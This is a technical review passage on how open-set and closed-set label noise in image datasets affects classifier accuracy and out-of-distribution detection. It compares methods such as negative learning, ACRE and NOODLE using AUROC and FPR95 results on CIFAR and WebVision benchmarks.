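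On real web data, relabelling can help even when most of the errors are open-set. Albert and colleagues list results for the first 50 classes of WebVision, where outside images make up about four-fifths of the wrong labels. DivideMix scored 77.32% and DSOS 78.76%, compared with 75.44% for mixup, which trains on blended images without trying to find the wrong labels. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to how they treat outside images, but the benefits of DivideMix evidently outweighed any harm from forcing such images into known classes.

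### Learning what an outside image is not

Several methods keep images from outside the known classes in training without relabelling them as ordinary members of a class. ODNL gives them constantly changing random labels, and CECL, the method in *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, uses the less similar ones to mark the space between classes. In 2025, Pan and colleagues set out to use mixed noisy data as well as identify it.

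A 2026 method by Sun and colleagues uses *negative learning*, which teaches the network that an image does not belong to a certain class. It first sets aside images whose labels agree well with the network's predictions, or with those of similar images. For each remaining image, it compares the predictions for two altered copies and treats the image as open-set noise if the predictions differ a lot, and as closed-set noise otherwise.

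For a suspected outside image, the method picks the class that a running average of the network considers least likely. If the network gives this class a probability of p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

An image of a leopard might be used to train the network on the true statement "this is not a lorry", without requiring the network to classify the leopard as a cat.

The team compared this with other treatments on CIFAR80N-O, while keeping the rest of the method the same:

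| Treatment of suspected outside images | 50% symmetric (nominal) | 40% asymmetric (nominal) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.86 | 60.34 |
| Several candidate labels | 60.34 | 62.00 |
| Roughly equal probabilities for all classes | 61.07 | 62.15 |
| Negative learning | 62.70 | 63.06 |

Negative learning beat deletion by almost three percentage points in both tests. For suspected closed-set noise, using a set of candidate labels worked best, at 62.70% and 63.06%, compared with 61.19% and 62.12% for negative learning. This fits the difference between the two kinds of noise, since the candidates may well include the true class of a mislabelled cat but can't include that of a leopard, which belongs to none of the dataset's classes.

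It is less clear that negative learning itself produced the gain. Negative learning pushes down the network's score for the chosen class in proportion to the probability the network assigns to that class. With 80 classes, the least likely one will usually have a probability far below 1%, so training against it changes the network very little. In a separate test without the method's consistency terms, which encourage stable predictions and features, adding negative learning on outside images raised accuracy only from 56.42% to 56.75%.

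One of those consistency terms trains the features on every image, including suspected outside ones. If deleting the suspected outside images also removed them from this term, part of the three-point gain may have come from training the features on more images. The outside images would then have helped mainly as unlabelled data.

*GAMR* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates artificial points instead of finding outside images. The points lie in the empty regions of feature space between the known classes, and the network is trained to treat these regions as belonging to no class. This should make each class more compact and wrong labels easier to spot. However, any real outside images remain in the training set. If a leopard is among the images with suspect labels, the method still gives it a sharpened prediction as its new label, as DivideMix does.

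## Damage that test accuracy does not show

A network that has learned to label leopards as cats may lose little or no test accuracy, but it will probably mislabel any leopard it receives in use. Accuracy depends only on which class the network ranks highest for images of known classes. OOD detection, the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the known classes, depends on how confident the network is about images of those classes compared with other images. Noise can change this difference in confidence without changing accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both accuracy and OOD detection, since a mild effect on accuracy is little evidence of how robust a network is to open-set noise.

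### Measuring detection

The simplest detector uses the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), which is the highest probability the network gives to any known class. If it falls below a chosen threshold, the detector treats the input as coming from outside. Two common measures of how well this works are

- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random known-class image scores higher than a random outside image, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing
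- *FPR95*, the share of outside images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images, where lower is better.

For example, suppose a test contains five images of known classes and four outside images:

| Images | MSP |
|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Outside, network trained without leopards | 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Outside, network trained on leopards labelled "cat" | 0.85, 0.70, 0.97, 0.30 |

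For the first network, the known-class image scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Accepting at least 95% of the five known-class images means accepting all of them, which requires a threshold of 0.60. Two of the four outside images also pass that threshold, so the FPR95 is 50%.

The second network classifies the third outside image, a leopard, as a cat with high confidence, so the AUROC falls to 13/20, or 0.65, and the FPR95 rises to 75%. The scores of the known-class images and the accuracy stay the same.

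### Detection on CIFAR100-O

Feng and colleagues measured detection by MSP on CIFAR100-O, with the easy and hard open-set noise described earlier. These are the AUROC values for ordinary cross-entropy training:

| Noise rate | Easy noise | Hard noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.804 | 0.770 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.065 |
| 30% | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.081 |
| 40% | 0.754 | 0.664 | 0.090 |

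Hard noise harmed accuracy less than easy noise did, but it harmed detection more. As hard noise rose from 10% to 40%, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and AUROC by 0.106. The same increase in easy noise lowered accuracy by 13.2 points and AUROC by 0.050. Someone who chose between the two networks at 40% noise by accuracy alone would pick the one that is much worse at detecting outside images.

The two loss functions designed to tolerate wrong labels did not solve the problem. Generalised cross-entropy had a lower AUROC than ordinary training in all eight tests. With 20% or more easy noise, symmetric cross-entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary training, but it had a lower one at every level of hard noise.

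In the fitted case, with a linear layer on frozen features, out-of-distribution detection steadily improved as Feng and colleagues added easy noise, but hard noise still harmed it. They leave the explanation to future work, but it may lie in the label probabilities. A network that has learned the label probabilities of easy noise gives leopards the same probability for every class, and so the lowest possible maximum softmax probability (MSP). Easy noise would then have much the same effect as Outlier Exposure. Wei and colleagues also found that training on randomly labelled outside images made a network's predictions for such inputs less confident.

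The amount of noise may matter because a linear layer cannot separate leopards from cats perfectly. Suppose there are some cats and leopards it cannot tell apart, and the leopards' labels are spread evenly over ten known classes. If leopards make up 20% of these similar images, the fitted probability of "cat" for each image is 0.80 + 0.20/10 = 0.82. If they make up 60%, it is 0.40 + 0.60/10 = 0.46. Cats that do not look like leopards keep their high scores, so the extra noise makes leopards easier to detect on average.

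### Outside images labelled by resemblance

In *Visual Out-of-Distribution Detection in Open-Set Noisy Environments*, He, Han and colleagues (2024) also found that labels based on resemblance harm detection more than random labels do. They trained a classifier on clean data, used it to label outside images, and added the images to the training set with those labels. Detection worsened as they raised the share of such images from 30% to 70%.

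Their example is a dataset with a class for shoes, a few of which have zebra stripes. If the training set also contains zebras labelled "shoe", the network learns to associate stripes with shoes and will accept new zebras as shoes.

AUROC fell on CIFAR100-O even with easy noise. He and colleagues describe randomly labelled outside images as harmless or even helpful to detection, but they rely partly on earlier work such as Outlier Exposure, which does not give outside images wrong labels. The CIFAR100-O results are a better guide to ordinary training from scratch.

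The paper's own method, ACRE, moves suspected outside images to an extra class and uses the probability of that class as the detection score. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and 20% noise from TinyImageNet, ordinary training with MSP reached an AUROC of 0.725, and ACRE reached 0.878. Training with ACRE but scoring with MSP reached only 0.742. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring images by the probability that they belong to none of the known classes. The outside test images came from the same collection as the noise, which probably made them easier to detect.

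### How closed-set noise affects detection

Feng and colleagues' discussion of detection does not cover closed-set noise, but Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied it in *A noisy elephant in the room*. They trained 396 classifiers with clean labels, human labelling errors or artificial closed-set noise, and tested 20 detectors on each. With only 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC dropped by over 5%.

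They trace much of the damage to known-class images that the network misclassifies. MSP was typically no better than guessing at telling these from outside images, however accurate the classifier was. AUROC is an average over the known-class images, so it can be split as

AUROC = a · R + (1 − a) · W

where a is the accuracy, R is the AUROC for correctly classified images and W is the AUROC for misclassified ones. If R is 0.9 and W is 0.5, lowering accuracy from 95% to 70% reduces the overall AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78, even though the outside images look no different to the network.

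The same formula gives a rough idea of what happened on CIFAR100-O. If W was also about 0.5 there, the results imply these values of R:

| Noise | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Implied R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% easy | 84.6 | 0.804 | 0.86 |
| 40% easy | 71.4 | 0.754 | 0.86 |
| 10% hard | 87.2 | 0.770 | 0.81 |
| 40% hard | 82.9 | 0.664 | 0.70 |

On this estimate, easy noise weakened detection only by causing more mistakes on the known classes. Hard noise also made outside images harder to tell from correctly classified ones, as expected if the network had learned to assign them known labels confidently. W is an assumed value, but if it is changed to 0.6, R still drops by about 0.12 for hard noise and less than 0.03 for easy noise.

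The pattern of closed-set errors also affects detection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that different types of noise at the same rate led to similar accuracy, but most detectors did worst with symmetric noise and best with human errors. When wrong labels are scattered at random, the network can't learn which images warrant lower confidence, so it becomes less confident about all known classes. Scattered labels therefore harm detection more than concentrated labels do in closed-set noise, but less in open-set noise.

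Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, provide figures for symmetric noise. They trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and averaged detection by MSP over six outside collections:

| Training labels | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.901 | 56.4 |
| 10% symmetric noise | 0.856 | 60.4 |
| 30% symmetric noise | 0.830 | 62.6 |
| 50% symmetric noise | 0.744 | 76.1 |
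| Human labels, about 40% wrong | 0.855 | 60.2 |

AUROC falls by about 0.07 as symmetric noise rises from 10% to 40%, with the 40% value estimated by linear interpolation between the results at 30% and 50%. This drop is between those caused by easy and hard open-set noise on CIFAR100-O. The networks, known classes and outside images all differ, so the comparison cannot settle which kind of noise harms detection more. It does suggest that open-set noise, although less harmful to accuracy, is not necessarily less harmful to detection.

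Al Azad and Ibrahim also propose NOODLE, which combines a correction for noisy labels with a constraint on the features. In each batch, it finds as many main directions in feature space as there are classes and penalises the part of the features outside them. With 50% symmetric noise, NOODLE had an FPR95 of 27.3%, compared with 31.4% for the best existing method they tested.

### Accurate methods that detect poorly

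A method that restores accuracy under label noise does not necessarily restore detection. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained networks with seven methods for noisy labels, again using only methods' standard closed-set objectives and no outside images. They then froze the networks and scored each test image by its *energy*,

E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

where z_c is the network's score for class c before it converts the scores into probabilities. High energy suggests an outside image.

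The table shows results for five of the methods on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise. The "near" outside images came from CIFAR-10, and the "far" ones came from five less similar collections, such as images of house numbers and textures.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 0.761 | 0.639 | 90.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 0.757 | 0.761 | 71.3 |
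| PSSCL | 77.0 | 0.774 | 0.732 | 73.5 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 0.768 | 0.604 | 92.1 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 0.478 | 0.566 | 96.4 |

ProMix, the most accurate method, was much worse than UNICON and PSSCL at detecting far images. RRL was less than three points behind PSSCL in accuracy, but it was slightly worse than guessing at detecting near images.

Mao and colleagues call the underlying problem *uncertainty collapse*. Known-class images that the network misclassifies with low confidence get the same scores as outside images and have similar features. Switching from clean to noisy labels lowered DivideMix's AUROC for separating misclassified images from outside ones from about 0.71 to about 0.50, even though DivideMix made fewer mistakes. In the formula above, W fell while a rose, so the number of mistakes cannot explain the change.

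To test whether the problem is reversible, they generated artificial outliers near the class boundaries in feature space and trained the network to distinguish them from trusted known-class images by their energy scores. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, this raised PSSCL's AUROC for far images from 0.875 to 0.937 and its accuracy by half a percentage point. It helped less consistently with near images.

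Most of these results come from single runs, and some look like copying errors. For example, five of six methods have exactly the same AUROC for two different sets of human labels. Accuracy and detection also sometimes agree. On Food-101N, a collection of food pictures with real label errors, RRL was the best method on both. Still, the large differences on CIFAR-100 are hard to dismiss as chance.

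Noise does not cause every such gap, however. Al Azad and Ibrahim tested Co-teaching with a detector that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. With about 40% of the human labels wrong, Co-teaching was more accurate than ordinary training (86.3% against 80.8%), but the detector's AUROC was only 0.607, compared with 0.929 for ordinary training. Co-teaching's AUROC was just as low with clean labels (0.582), so the method or its implementation must be responsible.

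### Whether a classifier needs to detect outside images

A classifier that only receives images of its known classes may not need detection. For instance, a camera on a production line that makes ten products might never photograph anything else. Accuracy is then the right measure, and hard open-set noise lowers it only slightly. Detection also doesn't help a system that must always give an answer, because the system will get every outside image wrong however low its confidence is.

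Few classifiers trained on web data are guaranteed to receive only images from known classes. If a search for "jasmine" returned cartoon characters when a team collected its training images, it will probably return them again when the team uses the classifier to sort new results. *NGC* (2021) criticises most earlier work on noisy labels for considering images from outside the known classes only in training, not at test time.

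The weight AUROC deserves also depends on what happens to the images a detector flags. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues question whether a detector should leave misclassified images of known classes unflagged. If a person checks every flagged image, flagging a cat that the network has mistaken for a dog is useful, yet it lowers AUROC. For such a system, AUROC exaggerates the harm from symmetric closed-set noise, which makes the network less confident about images it gets wrong. It does not exaggerate the harm from hard open-set noise in the same way, because a leopard that the network confidently labels "cat" is not flagged for the person to check.
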